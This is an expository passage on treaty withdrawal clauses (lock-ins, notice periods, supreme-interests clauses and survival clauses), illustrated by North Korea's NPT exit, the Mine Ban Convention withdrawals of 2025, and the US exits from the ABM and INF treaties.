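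The United States used withdrawal to press for change at two UN bodies, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the cultural organization UNESCO. It left them in the 1970s and 1980s, stopped funding them, and rejoined after they had changed their behavior. The Soviet Union and its allies had walked out of several UN agencies in the 1950s and later returned. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities went further. They withdrew from the old GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new WTO, whose members had to accept its rules as a package. Developing countries that refused the package would lose the access they had to the two largest markets under the old rules.

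That last example depended on market power, which few countries have. If a small state threatens to leave a large treaty, the other parties may not care. Some states leave under pressure from others. In the early 2000s the European Union told countries applying for membership to denounce their investment treaties with the United States, though it later accepted amendments instead.

States also withdraw for reasons unrelated to bargaining. Three Caribbean states left human rights agreements in the late 1990s after international bodies interpreted the agreements in a way that made executions almost impossible. Other exits are administrative, as when a state ratifies the revised version of certain ILO conventions and automatically leaves the older one. An exit clause designed only to stop opportunists would also hinder these states.

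### Leaving after learning who gains

In Koremenos's learning model, governments discover how an agreement divides the gains and then renegotiate. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) examines what happens if they can simply leave. In this model, the agreement favors one of two parties, but neither knows which at first. They find out as disputes arise and judges rule on points that the text left unclear.

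Let *p* be the shared belief that the agreement favors the first party. Rulings for the favored party arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and each is worth *h*. The other party never wins one. Outside the agreement, each party would receive a steady *s* a year. If rulings would come equally fast whichever party the agreement favors, both stay as long as:

*s*/(λ*h*) ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *s*/(λ*h*)

Suppose a ruling comes every two years on average and is worth $8 million to the favored party, while staying out is worth $1 million a year to each party. The favored party then gains an average of $4 million a year from the agreement, so each party will stay if it sees at least a 25 percent chance of being the favored one. The first ruling shows which party is favored, and the other leaves at once. The agreement therefore lasts two years on average, although it produces twice as much as the parties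 could earn apart.

Bowen and colleagues conclude from this that infrequent rulings may be best if an agreement also benefits outsiders, such as consumers who pay less for imports, because both parties stay in while the outcome is uncertain. If the odds are even at the start, the ideal rate is the lowest at which both would still join, about one ruling every four years in this example. If the outside benefits are small, frequent rulings are better because the parties want to collect their winnings soon.

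The parties can also learn from the absence of a ruling. If rulings for the first party would come faster than rulings for the second, a long wait suggests that the agreement favors the second. The first party grows steadily more pessimistic and may withdraw before any judge has ruled.

Bowen and colleagues have the WTO's appeals court in mind. The United States kept losing cases there about its use of protective tariffs, accused the judges of overreach and disabled the court in 2019. They also mention the USMCA, under which the United States lost a large case about car parts in January 2023. Both examples show a government growing dissatisfied with an agreement as the rulings came in, but the model predicts a sudden exit, and the United States left neither agreement. A government seldom learns everything about a treaty from one ruling, and a treaty usually covers many subjects, so a government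 that loses on tariffs may still gain elsewhere. The parties in the model can also leave immediately and without penalty, which most real withdrawal clauses are written to prevent.

### Lock-ins

Many treaties bar withdrawal for an initial period. Helfer found other patterns in handbooks for treaty drafters. Some treaties let a party leave at any time, some only at fixed intervals, and some only on a particular occasion, such as a named event.

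The Paris Agreement bars a country from giving notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for that country, and then requires a year's notice. President Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave, but it could not give notice until November 2019, and the withdrawal took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. His successor rejoined in February 2021, so the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days. The two waiting periods together happened to last four years, the length of a presidential term. Rejoining started a new three-year period, which ended in February 2024. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, only the year's notice could delay a second withdrawal.

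Lock-ins, the waiting periods before any party can leave a treaty, suit what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a government's best policy today will not look best to it or its successor when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a country that wants foreign companies to build power plants has good reason to promise them fair treatment, but less reason to keep that promise once the plants are built. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found that treaties addressing such problems had longer lock-ins.

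### Notice periods

The most common notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample were twelve months and six months. Finke recommends four months for an agreement to limit AI, and calculates that this would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in the sample with a recorded notice period, so nearly three-quarters set a longer one.

Koremenos and Nau attribute the differences to what they call an enforcement problem, which arises when each party would gain by cheating while the others comply. Treaties with this problem had longer notice periods. Suppose a state would need twelve months to build a banned weapon, and its neighbors would need fifteen to prepare a defense. If the state withdraws without notice and starts building that day, its neighbors are exposed for three months. A three-month notice period closes this gap because the neighbors can start preparing while the state is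 still bound by the treaty. It also removes the advantage of surprise, which gives the state less reason to withdraw.

Environmental treaties pose the same difficulty, since each country benefits from the others' restraint whether or not it restrains itself. Peacock (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, notes that earlier scholars expected withdrawal clauses to reduce this free riding, especially clauses with relatively long notice periods.

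Arms treaties don't fit this explanation well. Governments have strong reasons to cheat on them, yet the supreme-interests treaties compared earlier require only three to six months' notice. This is probably because delay also hurts a state that faces a real danger. If an outside power is building the banned weapon, the treaty's members must wait out the notice period before they can respond. A longer period protects the parties that stay but harms a party with good cause to leave, and governments negotiating about their own survival tend to imagine themselves as the one leaving. This reasoning also assumes that the departing state does not begin work in secret, which only inspection can establish.

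### The Mine Ban Convention in 2025

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel land mines, requires a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons. If the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, it stays bound until the conflict is over. The idea comes from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 on the victims of war. A state that denounces one of these conventions during a conflict stays bound until peace is concluded and the people the convention protects have been released and sent home.

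Five European members gave notice in the summer of 2025: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on June 27, Finland on July 10 and Poland on August 20. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they explained that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made their situation far more dangerous. Russia had never joined the convention. None of the five was at war, so their withdrawals took effect on schedule between December 2025 and February 2026.

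The notice period kept the five governments from making or acquiring mines for six months and gave other members and campaigners time to argue with them, but none changed its mind. The danger they described was going to last for years, so a six-month delay mattered little to countries that expected to need mines later, if at all. The duty to give reasons did not deter them either, because they were glad to state their reasons and the convention appoints nobody to judge those reasons.

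President Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 on Ukraine's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, but a notice of withdrawal could not have taken effect before the war ended. In July, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention's operation instead. Other members objected that the text has no provision for suspension. General treaty law does allow suspension on certain grounds, including a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. But war is hard to call unforeseen here, because the convention bans mines "under any circumstances" and specifies what happens if a member at war tries to leave.

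The rule against withdrawing during a war thus bound the one country under attack, while its neighbors left freely. The drafters intended this, because they wanted the ban on mines to apply when armies are most tempted to lay them. But the rule also gives any government that fears a war a reason to withdraw before it starts. The rule could not make Ukraine comply, and it could only ensure that most other members would still consider Ukraine's use of mines a breach.

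### The supreme-interests clause

Most withdrawal clauses do not require a state to give reasons. Helfer describes the typical notice as a short, formal letter that gives little more than a date. Arms treaties are the main exception, and most take the wording of their clauses from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

American negotiators wanted a right to withdraw from the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in case a country outside it, above all China, began testing. Soviet negotiators thought such a clause unnecessary because, in their view, any sovereign state could leave a treaty that endangered it. The final text accommodated both positions by letting each party withdraw, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The ABM Treaty later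 copied this ground. A withdrawing party must give the other parties three months' notice, but it does not have to name the events.

Later drafters kept the formula and added to the procedure:

| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | Must the state name the events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty, 1963 | Three months | The other parties | No |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | The other parties and the UN Security Council | Yes |
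| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The other party | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | The other parties, the treaty's executive council, the UN Secretary-General as depositary, and the Security Council | Yes |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Twelve months, or longer if the state is then in an armed conflict | The UN Secretary-General as depositary | Yes |

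A depositary is the government or official that keeps the treaty's records and passes notices on to the parties. Notice to the Security Council serves a different purpose, because the Council can treat a withdrawal as a threat to peace and impose sanctions even though the treaty permits the withdrawal.

The formula is a weak legal test because the departing state itself decides whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. An outsider could easily check only the requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject, which should stop a government from leaving an arms treaty over a fishing dispute. But no treaty in the table lets a court or a vote of the parties reject a withdrawal on that ground. The United States relied on the same formula to leave the ABM and INF treaties.

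The duty to give reasons may matter more at home than abroad. Helfer and two colleagues studied human rights treaties that let governments suspend certain rights in an emergency if they notify the other parties. They found that the governments most likely to use these provisions were stable democracies with strong courts. These governments usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long, apparently to persuade judges and voters that the measures were necessary. Governments without such an audience gave less information and kept their emergencies going for years. If withdrawal works in the same way, a supreme-interests clause mainly constrains governments that have to answer to a parliament or a court.

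### North Korea and the NPT

North Korea was the first party to give notice under the NPT's withdrawal clause. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found that its declarations of plutonium did not match their measurements, and in February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It cited two extraordinary events: a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the agency's demand, which it called unjust.

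The United States, Britain and Russia, the NPT's three depositaries, questioned whether North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty. Demands for inspection are part of how the NPT works, and a state that could leave over such a demand could escape the treaty just as inspectors were about to catch it. But the three governments had no power to declare the notice of withdrawal invalid. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider and imposed no penalty.

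The notice period proved more useful than the stated reasons. It gave the United States a deadline for opening direct talks, which North Korea had long wanted. On June 11, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the two governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. The talks led in 1994 to a deal that froze its plutonium production. North Korea had used exit as pressure, in Helfer's sense, and the three-month notice period was long enough for this to work, whereas immediate withdrawal would have left no time to bargain.

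The 1994 deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret program to enrich uranium. On January 10, 2003, North Korea announced that it was ending the suspension of its withdrawal notice. By its count, 89 days of the notice period had already run, so it needed to wait only one more day.

Nothing in the NPT allows a party to suspend a notice of withdrawal and resume it a decade later. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice before it takes effect, and the simplest reading of the 1993 statement is that North Korea did so in substance. North Korea would then have needed to give a new notice, with new reasons, and wait another three months. On North Korea's reading, a state could give notice once, suspend it on the last day and keep a permanent right to leave at a day's notice, which would defeat the purpose of the notice period.

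The other parties to the NPT have never ruled on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. At their next meeting, in the spring of 2003, the chairman took charge of North Korea's nameplate himself so that the delegates would not have to decide whether to display it. Some governments did not want to accept the withdrawal, and others saw no benefit in arguing about it. The Security Council discussed the case in April 2003 but did not agree on a statement. It imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate.

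Whichever view is right, the practical difference was small. If North Korea's announcement counted as a fresh notice, its withdrawal took effect in April 2003 instead of January, still more than three years before its nuclear test. Stricter rules on counting days would not have helped. A larger gap is that the clause does not cover the reactors, materials and training a state obtained as a member. The IAEA's inspection agreement with such a state ordinarily lasts only while the state belongs to the NPT, so a state can build up its nuclear industry under the treaty, then leave and dismiss the inspectors.

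The Security Council tried to narrow this gap in 2009. It affirmed the existing rule that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It also encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer withdraws. The buyer's duties after withdrawal would then come from sales contracts instead of the treaty, and they would work only if the seller could enforce them against a government that has just decided to build a nuclear weapon.

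### Duties after exit

Other treaties set out in their own text what happens after a state withdraws. A state that leaves the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it incurred as a party. After Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights could still hear complaints about acts committed before the withdrawal took effect, even if the harm continued afterward.

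The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 has one of the longest survival clauses in force. The treaty protects foreign investors in energy and lets them take governments to arbitration. A member may give notice of withdrawal only after five years of membership, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. Investments that exist on that date keep the treaty's protection for another twenty years. This applies to foreign investments in the departing country and to its own companies' investments in other member countries.

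Italy, the first country to test the clause, left the treaty on January 1, 2016. Later that month it refused a British company, Rockhopper, permission to produce oil from a field off its Adriatic coast, because parliament had just restored a ban on drilling near the shore. Rockhopper began arbitration in 2017, and in 2022 the arbitrators awarded it about €190 million plus interest, even though Italy had left the treaty before refusing permission. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators.

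Many European governments came to see the Energy Charter Treaty as an obstacle to closing coal mines and gas fields. France, Germany and Poland left in 2023, and the European Union's withdrawal took effect in June 2025. Investments made before then remain protected for twenty years, until 2045. That is most of the time left for a climate policy that aims to eliminate most emissions by 2050, so leaving changed little except for new projects.

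Survival clauses last so long because of the commitment problem. A power plant takes decades to pay for itself, and investors would put less trust in a promise that a government could cancel on a year's notice. A survival clause gives them much of the security of a permanent treaty while leaving the government free to end its promises to future investors. In the escape model, though, the clause may make leaving too hard for a government whose circumstances have really changed, because it can get out early only by paying whatever the arbitrators award.

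States can weaken a survival clause if enough of them agree. In June 2024 the European Union and 26 of its 27 members declared, citing a 2021 judgment of the EU's highest court, that the treaty's arbitration provisions had never applied to disputes between an EU investor and an EU country. Arbitrators and judges elsewhere have often rejected that argument, and investors have asked courts in London and Washington to enforce awards against EU governments. The declaration also does not affect investors from Japan, Switzerland or Britain, which has left the EU, because those countries' governments have not given up their companies' rights.

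## The US withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties

The final articles of the ABM and INF treaties are nearly identical, with the same unlimited duration, supreme-interests clause and six months' notice. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 without accusing Russia of breaking it. It left the INF Treaty in 2019 after more than four years of publicly accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

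| | ABM Treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | October 3, 1972 | June 1, 1988 |
| Main rule | No nationwide missile defense | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers |
| Scheduled review | Every five years | None |
| Joint commission | Met at least twice a year | Met when either side asked |
| On-site inspections | None | For 13 years |
| US notice | December 13, 2001 | February 2, 2019 |
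| Events named | The spread of missiles and of weapons of mass destruction | Russia's violation of the treaty |
| End | June 13, 2002 | August 2, 2019 |

### What the ABM Treaty limited

The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains the thinking behind the 1972 treaty. If one superpower built widespread missile defenses, the other would add missiles until it was sure that enough could get through. Limits on offensive weapons therefore seemed to require limits on defenses.

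The ABM Treaty allowed each side up to 100 interceptor missiles per permitted site. After the 1974 protocol cut the number of sites to one, the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose to defend missile silos in North Dakota, but shut the site down in 1976, months after completing it.

Other articles of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* were meant to prevent either side from preparing a larger defense while staying within these numbers. Large radars take years to build, so Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they would be poorly placed to guide interceptors. Article V banned developing and testing defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Article IX banned deployment abroad. Neither side could give its other air and missile defenses the ability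 to stop long-range missiles, but the treaty did not specify how to tell whether a system had that ability.

### Twenty years of reviews

The two governments discussed compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission, which also handled the treaty's reviews. A treaty history on the website of Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace organization, describes the commission's early years as successful. Whenever the United States questioned a Soviet activity, either the activity stopped or the Soviet Union provided information that eased American concerns. At the first review, in 1977, both sides agreed that the treaty was working and needed no amendment.

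In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, but the United States concluded that it was an early-warning radar being built where the treaty prohibited one. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, President Reagan instructed his delegation to use the 1988 review to get the Soviet Union to dismantle this radar and another at Gomel. The review ended without agreement. In 1989 the Soviet government promised to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar, and its foreign minister admitted that the radar had violated the treaty.

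The review gave the United States a scheduled occasion to press its complaint, although political change under Gorbachev probably did more to settle it. The United States had kept the treaty in force for six years while accusing the Soviet Union of a serious breach. It still valued the limits on Soviet defenses and had no missile defense of its own ready to deploy.

### Attempts to adapt the treaty

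The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving it unclear who was bound by the ABM Treaty. Five of the Soviet early-warning radars were now in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and the test range for interceptors was in Kazakhstan. Also in 1991, Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better defenses against such missiles, and some American officials wondered whether the new systems would count under the treaty as defenses against long-range ones.

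The treaty's regular review in 1993 took up both problems, according to a 1996 fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists. The Standing Consultative Commission then negotiated a dividing line between permitted and restricted defenses. Cerniello, in *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords*, reports that the talks took nearly four years.

The agreements of September 1997 exempted a missile defense from the ABM Treaty's limits if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometers a second and it was not tested against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometers a second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. Warheads from intercontinental missiles arrive at about 7 kilometers a second, so success against the slower targets would reveal little about a defense's ability to stop them. The same test limits applied to defenses with faster interceptors, and neither side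 could base these interceptors in space. The two governments could not agree on whether the faster systems were legal, so they left each country to judge its own.

A separate memorandum named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors and permitted them one site among them. The Clinton administration argued that this memorandum was not an amendment and did not need Senate approval. The Senate disagreed, and it attached a condition to its approval of another treaty requiring that the memorandum be submitted to it. Many senators did not want to save the ABM Treaty at all. Clinton planned to submit the agreements once Russia's parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on offensive weapons. Parliament did so in April 2000, and Russia ratified the dividing line the next month, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty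 at a Glance*. Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, so they never took effect.

By then the debate had shifted to defending the whole United States, which the ABM Treaty prohibited wherever the technical dividing line was drawn. North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998, and in 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy a nationwide defense against limited attack as soon as the technology allowed. Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a site in Alaska. Russia refused, and in September 2000 Clinton left the deployment decision to his successor.

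### The notice of December 2001

George W. Bush entered office wanting to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He discussed it with Vladimir Putin at a series of meetings in 2001 and proposed that their countries withdraw together, but Putin declined. Meanwhile, the United States stayed within the treaty's limits. In October 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed several radar tests that might have violated them.

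On December 13, 2001, the American ambassador in Moscow delivered the notice of withdrawal. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States also notified Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus that day, even though the memorandum naming them as parties had never taken effect. In the notice, the United States said that other countries and terrorist groups were trying to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and that some of those countries were developing long-range missiles. It made no complaint about Russia's compliance and described relations with Russia as cooperative.

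Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, said that the treaty hindered the development of defenses against terrorists and hostile states. He relied heavily on the attacks of September 11, but a missile defense could not have stopped the airliners used in them. The missile programs of countries such as North Korea were more relevant to the treaty, but they had been growing for years, and Bush had called for replacing the treaty in May 2001, four months before the attacks. The phrase "extraordinary events" thus covered a gradual change that the United States had been watching for some time.

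Russia did not contest the legality of the withdrawal. Lavrov (2001) circulated Putin's response at the United Nations in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*. Putin acknowledged the right to withdraw in exceptional circumstances. He called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to overcome missile defenses. But the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, voted 326 to 3 in January for a resolution warning of a new arms race, the Acronym Institute reports.

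The treaty ended on June 13, 2002. Two days later, the United States broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska.

### The end of START II

On June 14, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 strategic warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead. Arms-control experts valued the ban because an attacker might destroy ten warheads by hitting one silo holding such a missile, which gives each side a reason to fire first in a crisis.

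Russia had prepared this response in advance. Its April 2000 law ratifying START II, reprinted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), lists an American exit from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave START II. The United States therefore knew twenty months before it gave notice that leaving the ABM Treaty could lead Russia to withdraw from START II.

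Russia did not need the clause, because START II had never entered into force. Russia had made entry into force depend on American approval of the 1997 agreements, which Clinton never submitted. Under general treaty law, a state that has ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. Russia's announcement ended that lesser duty, so the United States lost a treaty that was already unlikely to take effect.

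### How much harm the ABM exit did

Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty on May 24, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. Both countries kept reducing their deployed strategic warheads, and by February 2018 each was below New START's limit. The American missile defense stayed small. By late 2017 it had 44 ground-based interceptors, fewer than half the number the ABM Treaty would have allowed at its single site. These facts are good evidence against the Duma's prediction of a rapid arms race.

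The argument that the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did serious harm is based on the kinds of weapons Russia built, not their number. On March 1, 2018, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile; Avangard, a gliding warhead that maneuvers on its way to the target; and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He described them as a response to the withdrawal and to the missile defenses that followed. In 2020 he said the withdrawal had forced Russia to begin developing hypersonic weapons.

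The dates only partly support Putin's account. Soviet engineers had begun work on gliding warheads in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's plan for defenses in space. Avangard entered service in December 2019, seventeen years after the ABM Treaty ended. Sarmat is also a replacement for a Soviet-era missile that was reaching the end of its life. Russia would probably have built some version of both anyway, and Putin had a political interest in blaming the United States.

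The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty allowed missile defense plans that Russia reacted to. In 2007 the United States proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland, which Article IX would have prohibited. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of space-based interceptors, which Article V would have prohibited. Russia's planners have to prepare for the defenses the United States might have in twenty years, and no treaty has limited these since 2002. The withdrawal therefore probably brought older Russian programs more money and a stronger justification, though it did not create all of them. START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads would also have ruled out Sarmat and the multiple-warhead Yars missiles that Russia began deploying around 2010. But many Russian officials already disliked the ban, because complying with it would have meant building hundreds of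 expensive single-warhead missiles to keep up with American numbers.

### The INF Treaty's permanent ban and temporary inspections

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

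The INF Treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Inspectors also watched the gates of one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, while the ban continued with no end date. This schedule suited monitoring the destruction of existing missiles and confirming that production had stopped, but it was less suited to catching a new missile twenty years later.

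The INF Treaty had no scheduled reviews. Its Special Verification Commission met only if one of the parties asked, and it had not met for more than a decade when the United States convened it in 2016.

Russian officials had begun to question the INF Treaty's missile ban long before the United States withdrew. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* traces their doubts to March 2005, when Russia's defense minister raised the possibility of withdrawing with US Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Russia complained that countries near its borders could build missiles that it could not. China, the largest example, had never joined the treaty. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a party. Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to adopt the ban in 2007,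 but China had little reason to give up most of its missile force when the two of them would not have to give up anything.

### The dispute over the 9M729

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The INF Treaty let either side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. It also allowed ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 kilometers. In 2018 American officials said they thought Russia had hidden the violation by first testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometers, then testing the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. They said each test would have looked legal by itself, but together the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

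Russia at first denied that the missile existed, then said that its maximum range was 480 kilometers. The Congressional Research Service records no progress on the dispute when the verification commission met in November 2016, and another meeting in December 2017 did not settle it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military officers and journalists. The United States and its allies stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at the outside of its container. They were right, but neither side proposed a test that both would accept.

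Russia's strongest counter-charge concerned the launchers at the American missile-defense site in Romania, which opened in 2016. These were a land version of the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Russia argued that the treaty banned any land-based launcher able to fire Tomahawks. The United States replied that it had never tested a Tomahawk from the Romanian system, whose software and equipment differed from the ship version's. On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 launcher on the ground. The test showed that Russia's worry was technically reasonable, though it did not prove that the Romanian site had violated the treaty.

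Russia also objected to armed American drones, which it said fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and to the target missiles used in American defense tests. The complaint about target missiles was weak because the treaty expressly allowed some research rockets. Neither complaint would have excused the 9M729. NATO governments supported the American finding on that missile, and Russia's evasive answers over several years made its denial hard to believe.

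### Using suspension and withdrawal together

NIPP (2018), an American defense think tank, urged the government in August 2018 to give notice of withdrawal from the INF treaty under its supreme-interests clause because of Russia's violations. It thought this could lead to a new treaty with stronger verification or free the United States to pursue other options. In October, Trump announced that he would leave the treaty, citing both Russia's and China's missiles. On December 4, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and gave it sixty days to return to compliance.

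On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations because of the breach and gave six months' notice of withdrawal because the same breach had jeopardized its supreme interests. Russia suspended its own obligations in response. The United States offered to stop the withdrawal if Russia destroyed its 9M729 missiles under verification, but Russia refused.

Suspension of the INF Treaty took effect immediately, but it was lawful only if Russia had committed a material breach. Withdrawal rested on the American government's own decision about its supreme interests, but it left the United States bound for another six months. By doing both, the United States could stop complying at once and still leave lawfully in August, even if the accusation against Russia later proved wrong. In March 2019, the Pentagon announced that it would start making parts for ground-launched missiles, work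 that the treaty would have prohibited before the suspension.

Suspending the INF Treaty while giving notice of withdrawal also removed most of the purpose of the notice period. The parties had six months to save the treaty, but neither considered itself bound by it. By contrast, the United States had no breach to invoke under the ABM Treaty, so it had to wait until June 2002 to start construction in Alaska.

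Pompeo's deadline was a month shorter than the period the Vienna Convention usually requires for objections. But the United States was not a party to the convention, and another month would hardly have mattered to Russia after more than four years of argument.

### The Russian moratorium

After the INF Treaty ended, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. He invited NATO governments to do the same, but they refused almost immediately because they believed Russia had already broken its promise by deploying the 9M729 (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). The United States had told allies in 2019 that four Russian battalions had the missile.

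In October 2020 Putin proposed that inspectors visit Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, to confirm that the 9M729 was not there, and that Russia inspect the American launchers in Romania and Poland. These inspections would have addressed each side's main accusation, though Russia would have kept the 9M729s it had elsewhere. The two governments exchanged further proposals in December 2021 and January 2022, and the United States said it was willing to discuss limits and inspections. It broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

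In 2024 the United States sent the Typhon, a ground-based launcher for Tomahawks, to the Philippines for exercises. That November, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. On August 4, 2025, Russia's foreign ministry announced that the conditions for the moratorium had disappeared and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it, the state news agency TASS reported in *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. The ministry cited the Typhon and the American Precision Strike Missile, whose original maximum range of 499 kilometers kept it just inside the INF limit. The US Army had tested the missile to a longer range in October 2021.

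The announcement changed little in practice, since both countries were already building and moving missiles that the INF Treaty had banned. In September 2026 Russia warned that American deployments of these missiles in Europe, especially in Norway, would remove the basis for talks on strategic arms, according to Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026).

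### Whether a president may withdraw alone

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it, but contains no rule on who may end one. Bush and Trump both gave notice without a vote in Congress.

The main case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, concerned a defense treaty with Taiwan that either side could end on a year's notice. President Carter gave notice in December 1978 as part of establishing relations with the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled in 1979 that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

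The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in December 1979 without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political question, meaning that the president and Congress had to settle it without the courts. Justice Lewis Powell disagreed, but thought the case premature because Congress as a whole had not opposed the president. Only Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action, on the narrow ground that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognize and that the end of the Taiwan treaty followed from recognizing Beijing. That reasoning would not cover the ABM or INF treaties.

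On June 11, 2002, two days before the notice period ended, Representative Dennis Kucinich and 31 other members of the House sued to stop the ABM withdrawal. A federal judge dismissed the suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, in December, six months after the treaty had ended. He held that the members lacked standing because they had suffered no personal injury, and that the case raised a political question, which courts do not decide.

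In practice, the lack of a ruling favors the president. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* counts more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States ended its support for an international agreement or organization, and finds that they were not confined to recent years or to unilateralist leaders. Defenders of presidential power point to this long practice and to the need for one person to speak for the country abroad. Opponents reply that a treaty is federal law under the Constitution, and that a president cannot repeal other federal laws alone.

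Congress has tried to limit treaty withdrawals in advance. A 2019 law required the president to notify it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. The Trump administration ignored this requirement in 2020, and the Justice Department argued that it was unconstitutional. A law passed in December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested either law. If Powell's view prevailed, a president who defied the NATO law would face a stronger legal challenge than Carter did, because Congress as a whole would have taken a position.

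Under these rules, a president facing a hostile Senate may also find it easier to leave an outdated treaty than to update it. The 1997 agreements to update the ABM Treaty needed 67 votes if every senator was present, so 34 opponents could have blocked them. Ending the treaty required only the president's decision.

### What different clauses would have changed

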